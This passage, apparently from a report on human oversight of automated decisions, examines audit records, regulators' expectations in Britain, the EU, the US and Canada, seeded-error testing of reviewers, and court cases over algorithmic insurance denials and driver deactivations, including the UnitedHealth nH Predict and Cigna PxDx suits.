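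Fooken and colleagues present this theory without data and do not claim to know anyone's motives. In 2020, American radiology's professional bodies supported assistive AI but opposed letting software read scans without a physician's confirmation. Their position fits the theory, but they also argued that performance varied between sites, which is a good reason for caution however radiologists are paid. Comparing radiologists paid per reading with salaried ones would be one way to separate the two explanations. Danish hospital doctors, for example, lose no fee when software replaces a reading. If they objected just as strongly to the same product, money would be a less likely explanation.

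### When people learn that nobody looked

The claim that review builds lasting trust assumes that people will keep believing the reviewer really examines the decisions. Former employees' accounts of Cigna's doctors signing refusals in batches show how people can lose that belief. Participants in the experiments above were never told afterwards that the reviewer had approved decisions without examining them, so the results measure how much people trust a process when they are promised review, not how much trust remains if they learn the promise was false.

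There are reasons to expect a sharp fall. Participants in Schaffernak and colleagues' study wrote that wrong AI output might bias a doctor's judgment and that her independence could strengthen their trust, so their trust depended on how they believed she worked. The prescribers in the American survey also distinguished between working and poor safeguards. They rated patient safety on a five-point scale, from much worse to much better than with software that never passes cases on. Software that passes cases on using unreliable confidence scores was rated 2.06, while software using reliable scores was rated 3.71. They considered a poor safeguard worse than none, perhaps because people relax when they think one is in place.

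An experiment could test whether the public feels the same. Researchers could show all participants the same refused insurance claim, telling one group that software had decided it and another that a doctor had reviewed it. They could tell a third group about the doctor's review and then reveal that it had taken about a second. If the third group trusted the insurer less than the first, rubber-stamping would be worse for trust than open automation. Participants could then choose an insurer with their own money at stake, to show whether the effect extended to their choices as well as their stated trust.

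A right to contest a decision may sustain acceptance better than a nominal human in the loop, because it gives the affected person something to use. Wang and colleagues point out that a nominal reviewer does not. But in their experiment a human decision raised acceptance by about 27 points and an appeal by about 16, so an employer that replaced its recruiters with an appeal process would lose some acceptance. Offering both an appeal and a human evaluation on request would raise acceptance by about 28 points if the two effects add up, roughly as much as a human decision. This gives British lenders, which are now allowed to refuse applicants automatically, a reason to make both options easy to find.

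Appeals can be a formality too. The job seekers valued an appeal without knowing how often it succeeded. At Cigna, the first doctor to hear van Terheyden's appeal upheld the refusal of a test that an outside reviewer later found necessary. If only 5 percent of people appeal, as Cigna expected, most will never find out whether the process works. A deployer can help them judge the process by publishing how many people appeal, how long they wait and how many decisions change. A high success rate may embarrass the deployer at first, because it shows how many contested decisions were wrong, but people need to know the rate when deciding whether to appeal.

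## Keeping records that stand up to a regulator's audit

Appeal statistics cover only the people who objected. A regulator's auditors also want to know what happened in the other cases. They usually arrive months after the decisions, too late to watch the reviewer at work, so they depend on what the deployer recorded at the time.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit framework for AI, lists what the regulator expects of deployers. A deployer should log each override with the reviewer's reasons. It should also have a written test plan that gives the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerated error rate, and report the results to senior management. Reviewers need suitable qualifications, training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions. Their job descriptions should reflect the reporting lines. If another company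 does the reviewing, the deployer has to check that it follows instructions and reviews decisions at the right stage.

A full record would let an auditor check the following:

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's identity and time of decision | Whether a person acted before the decision took effect |
| Qualifications and training | Whether she could understand the output and its limits |
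| Written authority, and what happened to her past overrides | Whether she could change a result, and whether managers let her changes stand |
| Files she opened and the output on her screen | Whether she had anything to judge the output against |
| Time spent on each case | Whether her caseload left time to read |
| Overrides with reasons | Which errors she finds, and whether the same fault keeps returning |
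| Sampling plan | Whether the deployer chose the cases to check before it knew the results |
| Test results | How many wrong outputs reviewers catch |
| Reports to management, with the response | Whether anyone acted on bad results |

The ICO expects reviewers to give their tasks appropriate time, and a deployer can hardly demonstrate that without recording the time spent on each case. The ICO does not explicitly ask for these timings or for the screen contents.

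The ICO also treats reviewers as a possible source of error. It wants deployers to log what a reviewer considered in reaching a final decision, and to have a way of reopening decisions if a "rogue" reviewer has been getting them wrong. Deployers can only identify that reviewer's decisions if they record the reviewer's name with each one.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that automatically log events while they run. Deployers must monitor how the systems operate and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties, among others. The logs mostly cover the system, and they must identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. A lender could therefore hold every log the Act requires and still have no evidence of what its clerk did. Six months may also be too short,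 since Van Terheyden's dispute with Cigna ended seven months after his blood test. A deployer that kept its logs only for the minimum period could delete them before a similar dispute ended.

### Four hundred cases and no overrides

Suppose an auditor opens a reviewer's log for one day and finds that the reviewer cleared 400 cases, at a median of 70 seconds each, and overrode none of the automated decisions.

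If her average time per case was close to the median, she spent 7 hours and 47 minutes on cases, a full working day with hardly a break. Half the cases took 70 seconds or less. She could read about 280 words in 70 seconds at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. That may be enough to check an employee's clocking-in record, but not to review a medical history.

The log may show no overrides for two very different reasons. The software may make only one error in 2,000 cases and the reviewer may examine every file, so on most days she has nothing to correct. Or the software may be wrong in 5 percent of cases and she may approve every decision without checking it, so about 20 wrong decisions take effect every day. Her agreement rate is 100 percent either way, and the two logs could be identical.

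A log with no overrides is still slightly suspicious, because even careful reviewers sometimes override correct outputs. A reviewer who did so 1 percent of the time would have only about a 2 percent chance of overriding none of 400 correct outputs. Genuine review is therefore likely to produce such a log only if the system is very accurate and the reviewer almost never overrides a correct output. Both are possible when the cases are simple, so the log is a reason to test the reviewer but doesn't prove rubber-stamping.

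Seeded errors would separate the two explanations. Over the next ten working days, the deployer could mix 40 known mistakes into 4,000 real cases. Suppose she again overrides none of the real ones:

- *She catches 30 of the 40.* Her detection rate is about 75 percent, and her clean record now means something. At that rate, the software is probably wrong in no more than about 0.1 percent of cases, or 4 in 4,000.
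- *She catches 2 of the 40.* Her detection rate is about 5 percent, and the same clean record is compatible with an error rate of 1.5 percent, or 60 wrong decisions in two weeks.
- *She catches none.* Her record gives no useful limit on the error rate at all.

The ICO suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information to find out whether the reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO lists this test as optional but expects every deployer to keep an override log. For the reviewer with 400 cases, the override log is empty, while the optional test would show whether that reviewer's input is meaningful.

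If a reviewer who handles 400 cases a day fails to review them properly, her caseload is probably the cause. At six minutes a case, she would get through only 70 in a seven-hour day. Even a 30-second note on each of the 400 cases would take her 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. The deployer could instead require her to give reasons for every override, but only for a random sample of the decisions she agrees with.

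### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO found the same problem in its study of recruitment software, in which many employers had mistaken automated decisions for human ones. According to *Recruitment rewired*, about 30 employers took part voluntarily, and the study was neither an audit nor an investigation.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same study, reports that employers generally said they required hiring managers to review candidates' scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage by hand. But employers could not consistently demonstrate what they had done to stop managers relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

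In one of the ICO's case studies, software rates each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicks to reject each candidate.

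This employer could produce much of what an auditor asks for, including training records, access to the full file and a named person responsible for every rejection. Average timings might not show how little time the manager spends on red candidates. If she spends six minutes on each of 50 green candidates and ten seconds on each of 150 red ones, her average is over a minute and a half. The auditor would have to separate the timings by colour, or check whether the manager opened the red candidates' answers.

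One hiring round can contain both kinds of decision. In this case, a person weighed up the successful candidates, while the software in effect rejected the others. The ICO expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in every decision about each candidate or to apply the legal safeguards.

Involving a person in every decision takes a lot of time. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Spending five minutes on each application would take 833 hours, or 119 seven-hour days. Employers told the ICO that automation had made hiring faster, and thoroughly reviewing every rejection would undo much of that gain.

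Many employers lacked the legal safeguards because they did not think they were making automated decisions. Their privacy notices often gave only general information about the tools or referred candidates to a supplier's policy. Some had not completed a full data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the law requires before high-risk processing. Many of the assessments the ICO read did not meet the minimum requirements. But many employers could build on the ordinary procedures they already had for contesting a hiring decision and getting a person to intervene. A few regularly checked their outcomes for bias.

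The study is a limited measure of how common the problem is. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than others or use more software. The ICO also looked at processes rather than outcomes, so the study cannot show how many suitable applicants missed out on a job because nobody read their answers.

But it is a good reason to distrust what deployers report about themselves. The ICO's draft impact assessment cites a government survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67 percent reported significant checking. These figures cover all uses of AI, including trivial ones, but the employers in the recruitment study would presumably also have said they check outputs. In another survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals, 37 percent said they fully automated rejections.

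The study led to some changes without any fines. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), published on 31 March, called on businesses to review their use of automated decisions in recruitment. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations.

### A refusal within a minute, and a fine in Hamburg

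Austria's data protection authority started with a single consumer's complaint. The German privacy blog datenschutz-notizen describes the case, which the campaign group noyb initiated. The consumer had applied online to Unsere Wasserkraft, an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part in the rejection.

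The supplier had relied on a score from KSV1870, a credit agency. Following the SCHUFA judgment, the authority held that the agency had itself made an automated decision, because its score was decisive. None of the exceptions applied to the agency, which had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent. In September 2025 the authority prohibited KSV1870 from using the complainant's data to calculate scores for automated decisions unless the complainant agrees. It accepted the supplier's own automated screening as necessary for entering a contract, but found that both companies had breached their transparency duties.

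The timing alone would have made any claim of human review hard to believe, and the consumer could prove the timing from two messages. But a slower refusal would not show applicants that anyone had read their forms, because a company could program its system to wait two days before sending it. An auditor would need the company's internal logs to find out.

Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros on 30 September 2025. The company had rejected credit card applications automatically, "without human intervention" in the authority's words. According to datenschutz-notizen, the authority imposed the fine because the company did not give meaningful information about the refusals and answered with boilerplate instead of an intelligible account of the logic, not because it left people out of the decision.

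A reviewer's signature on each refusal would not have given those customers an explanation. To explain a refusal months later, a company needs a record of the data, score, model version and cut-off used in the decision. Deployers who think of audit records mainly as proof that a human was present may neglect these details.

Neither company appears to have claimed that someone reviewed the refusals. The decisions show that regulators will reconstruct a process and punish poor explanations, but not how they would treat a reviewer who was present and did very little. The ICO's study is more useful on that question.

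### Why financial supervisors look beyond the reviewer

Banks and insurers also answer to supervisors responsible for the soundness of the whole firm, and some of these supervisors doubt that having a person check outputs is enough. In February 2026, people from the industry told the Bank of England that established controls were under strain as firms moved generative AI and AI agents into their core processes, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down* (Jakubowski, 2026). *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May, executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person check outputs.

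Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, took a similar view the following month. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic", and that better frameworks for governance and accountability may be needed. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, the official record of the speech, that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every four months in 2024, compared with every seven months in 2019. Longer tasks give a reviewer more steps to check before approving the result.

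Under overall accountability, a senior person answers for the whole process, including whether the firm should use the system, how many errors it will tolerate, how many reviewers it employs and when it will switch the system off. She cannot defend herself by saying that a clerk approved each case. The weakness is that she does not catch errors herself but learns about them from samples, seeded tests and complaints. A firm that stops reviewing cases therefore needs better evidence than before. A monthly report would not have shown that Frances Walter was unable to dress herself when her insurer stopped paying for her nursing home.

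#### Britain

British financial firms already have a framework of this kind. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. A regulator can act against her if the firm breaks the rules in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Mills Review, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched in January 2026 to examine AI in retail finance, left the regime unchanged. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

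Firms are still waiting for much of that clarity. While the FCA was preparing examples of good and poor conduct, the law firm Ropes & Gray advised them to be able to provide evidence of how their AI governance works in practice. The FCA published those examples in October in *AI in financial services* (2026). A month later, Rundle (2026) complained in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that the examples shed little light on what the regulator expects. Rundle is a partner at the law firm BCLP, and his clients would naturally like more certainty.

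Banks also follow a statement on model risk from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises them. It has applied since May 2024, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says it has "enforcement bite".

For a senior manager, the most useful records are the reports she received and notes of what she decided after reading them. These records can also count against her. If six months of reports showed that reviewers were catching only 5 percent of the errors planted to test them, and she changed nothing, she would struggle to show that she had taken reasonable steps.

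In October 2026 the ICO, the data protection regulator, took the same basic position as the financial supervisors, warning companies that they remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by ‘autonomous’ AI, says ICO*).

#### The United States

American bank regulators have moved towards lighter guidance. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong or misused. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, says the guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring, governance and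 controls, but sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, as well as simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. It covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It would therefore cover a bank's statistical credit score, but not a language model that drafts the refusal letter or a table of rules like the one Cigna used to match procedures with diagnoses.

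The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the excluded tools remain subject to the risk-management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general. But those expectations give little help in designing a review log for an AI agent. The agencies had not yet issued their planned request for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* on 9 July 2026.

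#### Canada

Canada, by contrast, is widening its rules. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from OSFI, the federal supervisor of banks and insurers, explicitly covers AI and takes effect on 1 May 2027. The 2017 version was for deposit-taking institutions, but OSFI's *Guideline E-23* letter confirms that the new one applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, so it also covers insurers that use software to decide claims.

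Senior management must define who is accountable for what, employ people with the right skills and keep the board informed about model risk. Institutions should be able to provide evidence that they have the structure and resources to do this. They must also keep an inventory of every model with more than negligible risk, including those bought from vendors, and keep retired models on it for a reasonable time. An auditor who wants to know which system refused a claim two years earlier could start by checking the inventory.

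Each model gets a risk rating, which determines how much the institution must document, how often it re-examines the model and how senior the model's approver must be. The guideline's "model reviewer" examines the model itself, not individual cases.

The rating is based on *inherent* risk, the risk before the institution adds controls, so a bank cannot count on a lower rating just because a clerk approves each refusal. The bank could argue for one, since the model's autonomy is a factor in the rating and a system that only makes recommendations is less autonomous than one that acts alone. But if the clerk approves everything, the bank would have trouble showing that the system is less autonomous. OSFI also expects institutions to reconsider a rating after a trigger such as a fall in performance or a material change in how they use the model. A decision to stop reviewing every case would seem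 to be such a change.

If a bank operates in all three countries, its managers have a personal duty in Britain, it may depart from the guidance in the United States, and it must keep a documented inventory and rating in Canada. It could use one set of review records for all three, provided the records cover the system's performance as well as the reviewers' clicks.

### What good records cannot show

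Crick proposes three tests of whether human involvement is real: controllability, authority and contestability. Without all three, in his view, a human in the loop can hide that the organisation has handed the decision to the machine. Records give only partial evidence of each. A job description can show that a reviewer was allowed to disagree, and a log can show that she once did, but an auditor has to interview reviewers, preferably without their manager present, to learn whether they have stopped disagreeing because the manager discourages it.

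Timings record how long a file was open, but not whether anyone was reading it. Written reasons are not much more reliable, because a reviewer may accept the system's output in five seconds and then write a plausible justification, or have a language model write it. An auditor who finds the same phrases in hundreds of files should be suspicious, but varied wording is no longer good evidence that a person thought about each case.

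Records can also look perfect when the decisions are wrong. If a patient in Utah's pilot leaves out an illness, the log will accurately show that a physician reviewed all the available information and approved the renewal. If an employer rejects a good applicant, it will probably never find out how well she would have done. And files that are each defensible can together hide an unfair pattern, as in the résumé experiment.

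Reviewers will adapt once they know what the auditor looks for. If the deployer sets a minimum of three minutes a case, some will leave the file open and answer their email. If a log without overrides attracts attention, a reviewer can protect herself by overriding a few borderline decisions each week, and some of those decisions will be worse as a result. The results of seeded errors or a blind second review are harder to fake. An auditor with only a day would learn more by having an experienced person decide 30 closed cases afresh than by reading the deployer's policy on human oversight.

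## How documented review fares in court

A court uses review records to decide whether the deployer broke a particular duty, whereas an auditor compares them with a regulator's general expectations. The duty may come from an insurance policy, data protection law or a public employee's right to a fair hearing, and a review that satisfies one duty may not satisfy another.

Few cases have reached a final judgment. The best-known American ones, against UnitedHealth and Cigna, were still at the evidence-gathering stage in late summer 2026, so much of what people repeat about them is allegation.

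### UnitedHealth's promise that clinicians decide

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against health insurers' practices, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that the medical records show the fractures, that someone appealed on Lokken's behalf and that the company did not cover his care after the refusal, but it denies most of the rest.

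Lokken's estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, in a proposed class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. The patients all had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors to make coverage decisions. The same model predicted that Frances Walter would need 16.6 days in a nursing home.

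UnitedHealth Group gives its account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Its subsidiary, naviHealth, employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, and about 122 physicians as medical directors. Coordinators can approve a stay in a nursing facility but cannot refuse one. If they cannot establish that the stay is medically necessary, they pass the case to a medical director, who reviews the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

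According to UnitedHealth, the tool helps staff plan what a patient will need after discharge. It also helps coordinators decide when to next check whether the patient still qualifies for coverage, although they can choose a different date. This second use could affect refusals even if everything else in the company's account is true. Suppose nH Predict estimates 17 days for one patient and 25 for another, and the coordinator schedules their reviews accordingly. The first patient can lose coverage a week earlier than the second, and the doctor who refuses it may never have seen either estimate.

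#### The 2025 ruling

UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case. To rule on such a request, a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (13 February 2025) therefore contains no finding about how the company used nH Predict.

The patients had not completed Medicare's four levels of appeal, which the law normally requires before anyone can sue. This requirement usually protects insurers from early lawsuits, but Judge John Tunheim excused the patients from it, at least for now, because they plausibly alleged that further appeals were futile and that they had suffered irreparable harm. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the final level, so that no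 case could reach a court.

Federal Medicare law also displaces state law on the subjects it covers. Five of the seven claims failed for this reason, including the claim that the insurer acted in bad faith. To decide that claim, the court would have had to judge whether the insurer was reasonable in refusing the care and in using nH Predict to do so, and Medicare's own rules govern that question.

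The two surviving claims concern the insurance contract. UnitedHealth told members in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, and did not mention artificial intelligence. The court could compare the company's conduct with those documents without applying Medicare's standards. In June 2025 Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims were limited to breaches of the documents.

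The case therefore continues because of a promise about who decides, and the court may never rule on whether nH Predict is accurate or whether Lokken needed more care. UnitedHealth could lose if doctors merely signed off on the model's suggestions, or win on this point if they made the decisions themselves, regardless of how good the decisions were.

The wording is also open to dispute because it names clinical staff as well as physicians. The company could argue that a nurse who consults a tool is still a staff member making a decision. The patients would answer that staff who may not depart from the tool are not deciding anything. An insurer could avoid the dispute by promising less, which is an unfortunate incentive, though Medicare's rules on coverage decisions would still apply to it.

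#### What the company had to disclose

UnitedHealth proposed to begin with a single factual question, whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians to refuse care to the named patients. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected that plan in September 2025. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, she decided which documents the company had to hand over:

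| Material the patients wanted | Must UnitedHealth produce it? |
|---|---|
| Policies and staff training for nursing-facility claims, from 2017 | Yes |
| Documents on the goals of nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions | Yes |
| Source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind nH Predict | No |
| Pay, performance reviews and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care | Yes, from November 2017 |
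| Savings the company expected on post-acute care when it bought NaviHealth | Yes |
| The company's overall value, revenue and profits | No |
| Members of its AI Review Board, and the board's oversight of nH Predict | Yes |
| Government investigations of its use of AI in these claims | Yes |
| Names and contact details of staff involved in ending coverage | Yes, for 300 members of the proposed class |

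The patients can see how the company paid and judged its reviewers, but not the code for nH Predict. This makes sense in a dispute about who decides, because the code would show how nH Predict arrives at a figure of 16.6 days, but not what happens to a coordinator who allows 25 days.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) alleges that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's recommendations. Potter cites internal NaviHealth documents, reported by STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days. For a stay of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If managers enforced such a target for individual patients, coordinators had almost no freedom, whatever their job descriptions said. If the target applied to an average across many patients, coordinators would have more freedom,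 but they would have to offset extra days for one patient with shorter stays for others. The patients would also need to show that similar pressure reached the medical directors, the only people who can refuse care. UnitedHealth denies the allegations.

The company also argued that records from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict, were irrelevant. Elkins disagreed because the patients are entitled to see what changed. She cited a Senate investigation that found the company's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after 2019. The patients' motion gives the rate as 8.7 percent in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022.

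The increase does not show that nH Predict made the decisions. NaviHealth took over these reviews in the same month that the tool came into use, so a stricter contractor could have produced the same rise without any software. Refusal rates at rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals could help separate the two explanations, because NaviHealth manages care there but, according to UnitedHealth, does not use nH Predict. If refusals rose just as much there, the tool would be a less likely cause. Elkins did not order the company to produce its policies for those facilities, because the patients had offered no evidence that the policies were relevant.

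The 300 class members could provide more direct evidence. If their lawyers questioned the staff and found no sign that the tool had influenced any of the 300 refusals, the true share of refusals it influenced would probably be below 1 percent. But this holds only if the 300 are chosen at random, and the order does not specify how the parties should choose them.

#### The "90 percent error rate"

The complaint in the nH Predict lawsuit alleges that about 90 percent of appealed refusals were reversed and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Potter traces the common claim that nH Predict is wrong 90 percent of the time to the first of these figures.

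On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2 percent to nearly 100 percent. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the 90 percent reversal rate is probably higher than the error rate for all refusals. UnitedHealth also disputes the figures.

Potter gives better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million prior authorization requests. Patients appealed about 12 percent of these refusals and won more than 80 percent of the appeals. At least 9.6 percent of all refusals were therefore overturned, and the figures don't show whether the rest were correct. They cover every insurer and every kind of care, so they don't measure nH Predict either.

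#### Where the case stands

UnitedHealth missed the original 30 March deadline for handing over documents. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting nearly nine years of records, and that Elkins gave it another month. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the public will not be able to read the documents, though some of their content may emerge as the case goes on.

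The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), dated 1 September, records that Elkins let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a defence against the claim for damages and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients argue that members overpaid for their insurance because of the unlawful use of nH Predict. UnitedHealth relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from recovering money on the ground that a price filed with a regulator was too high. The patients may therefore struggle to win compensation even if they prove that the company broke its promise.

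The defendants also point out in their amended answer, filed on 4 September, that the court has not certified a class, which would let the patients sue on behalf of others. Nearly three years after the suit began, the court also had not decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. Humana, another large insurer that used NaviHealth, faces a similar case.

### Cigna's medical directors and the button

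The lawsuit over PxDx, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in California in 2023 after ProPublica's report on the batch refusals. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) also cites ProPublica's figure that one doctor refused as many as 60,000 claims in a month. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds each, that would have taken the doctor 20 hours.

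The patients' health plans required a medical director to determine whether care was medically necessary. Cigna, which had already disputed ProPublica's account, argued in court that it met this requirement because its medical directors were the ones using the algorithm.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading in March 2025. He wrote that Cigna was treating the plan as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language. He called the interpretation an abuse of discretion. That standard is demanding because courts often defer to a company with the power to interpret a benefit plan, and step in only if its reading is unreasonable.

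This ruling is the closest an American court has come in either insurance case to saying how much legal weight a doctor's signature carries. Drozd's reading of the plan does not depend on how long the doctors actually spent reviewing claims, but the outcome of the case will. He assumed at this stage that the patients' account was true, and Cigna can still try to prove that its doctors did more than push a button.

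Drozd allowed at least some of the six named patients to continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties as a fiduciary, meaning someone who must manage a benefit plan in its members' interests. Some could also continue under California's unfair competition law. He dismissed other parts of the case:

- *Wrongful denial of benefits.* The patients had not identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to the tests or treatment. He gave them a chance to amend the complaint.
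- *Three patients' claims.* According to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their claims, so they had no standing to sue over it.

The first dismissal shows that proving a sham review is not enough to win payment for a particular claim. Van Terheyden could show that his test was necessary and that a doctor had refused it, but only because an independent reviewer had read his record. The second dismissal shows how much patients depend on the company's own records. A refusal letter signed by a medical director looks the same whether or not PxDx selected the claim, so a patient may have to sue before learning that the company used a different process.

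By August 2026 two named patients, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, were pursuing the case. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and that the two sides had agreed to share witnesses with a parallel PxDx case in Connecticut. They asked the court to allow questioning of Cigna's last corporate representative in mid-October and to give the patients until 29 October to apply for class certification. Cigna's reply would be due in January 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the suit began.

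### Uber, Ola and symbolic review

European courts have gone further, because data protection law lets them ask directly whether a person took part in a decision. On 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought by drivers, most of them from Britain, against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Both companies ran the relevant business through Dutch subsidiaries.

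In one case, Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Its software flagged unusual patterns, and Uber maintained that specialists on its risk team had investigated before anyone lost an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021 and concluded that the decisions were not solely automated.

The appeal court disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than purely symbolic. Uber had not explained its reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The court expected Uber to explain the review rather than expecting the drivers to disprove it, which made a large difference because drivers can rarely prove what happened inside a risk team.

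A conversation with the driver would have given the risk team information that the software lacked. Cancelled trips might look like fraud in the data but have an innocent explanation, such as a fault in the driver's phone. The conversation would not prove that the review was careful, since a company can listen to a driver without reconsidering its decision.

The other two cases concerned the daily management of drivers. The court treated several processes as automated decisions, including Uber's trip allocation and Ola's use of fraud probability scores, and ordered the companies to explain them. Trips are allocated within seconds, so nobody could review each allocation beforehand, and the companies therefore could not rely on human involvement.

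These rulings mainly gave the drivers a right to an explanation, which helps a driver contest a decision but does not show that the decision was wrong.

### What a public official has to find out

In Britain, people can ask a court to examine whether a public body made a decision lawfully, a process called judicial review. One ground for judicial review comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, but the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to abolish them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister in a judgment reported in 1977.

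Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, or the duty of sufficient inquiry. It applies to decision-makers whatever advice they receive.

Some public lawyers argue that the duty covers automated advice. If software recommends refusing a disability benefit, the official who signs the refusal should know roughly what data the software used, what it left out and how often it is wrong about similar claimants. Otherwise she cannot tell whether she needs more information. Under Robodebt, for example, an official who understood the income averaging would have known to ask for payslips.

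Officials rely on advice they could not produce themselves. A minister, for example, need not understand the chemistry behind a report on air pollution. Courts also largely let the public body decide how much to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it had enough information. An official would therefore probably not have to understand a model's code.

But an official often can't question a model the way a minister can question the scientist who wrote the report. The duty seems most useful where a fairly simple inquiry would have revealed the problem, for instance where the supplier had published error rates by type of claim that nobody at the agency read. The remedy is also limited, because a claimant who wins usually gets a new decision, which may be another refusal.

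A facial recognition case gives the argument some support, although it concerned a different duty. South Wales Police scanned faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. An officer checked each possible match before the police stopped anyone. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had broken its duty to consider equality, because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential.

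The court did not find that the software was biased, but it also did not accept the officer's check as a sufficient answer. It pointed out that people also make mistakes, especially in identifying faces. A deployer therefore cannot assume that having a person review the output makes up for failing to investigate the system beforehand.

### A teacher's score and a judge's sentence

The US Constitution forbids public authorities from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually includes notice and a fair chance to respond. A public job can count as property if the employer needs a good reason to end it. The rule does not generally bind private companies such as insurers.

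Houston's school district rated teachers partly on scores from EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The scores could contribute to a teacher's dismissal. SAS kept the method secret, and the district did not verify the scores. Correcting a mistake in one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores.

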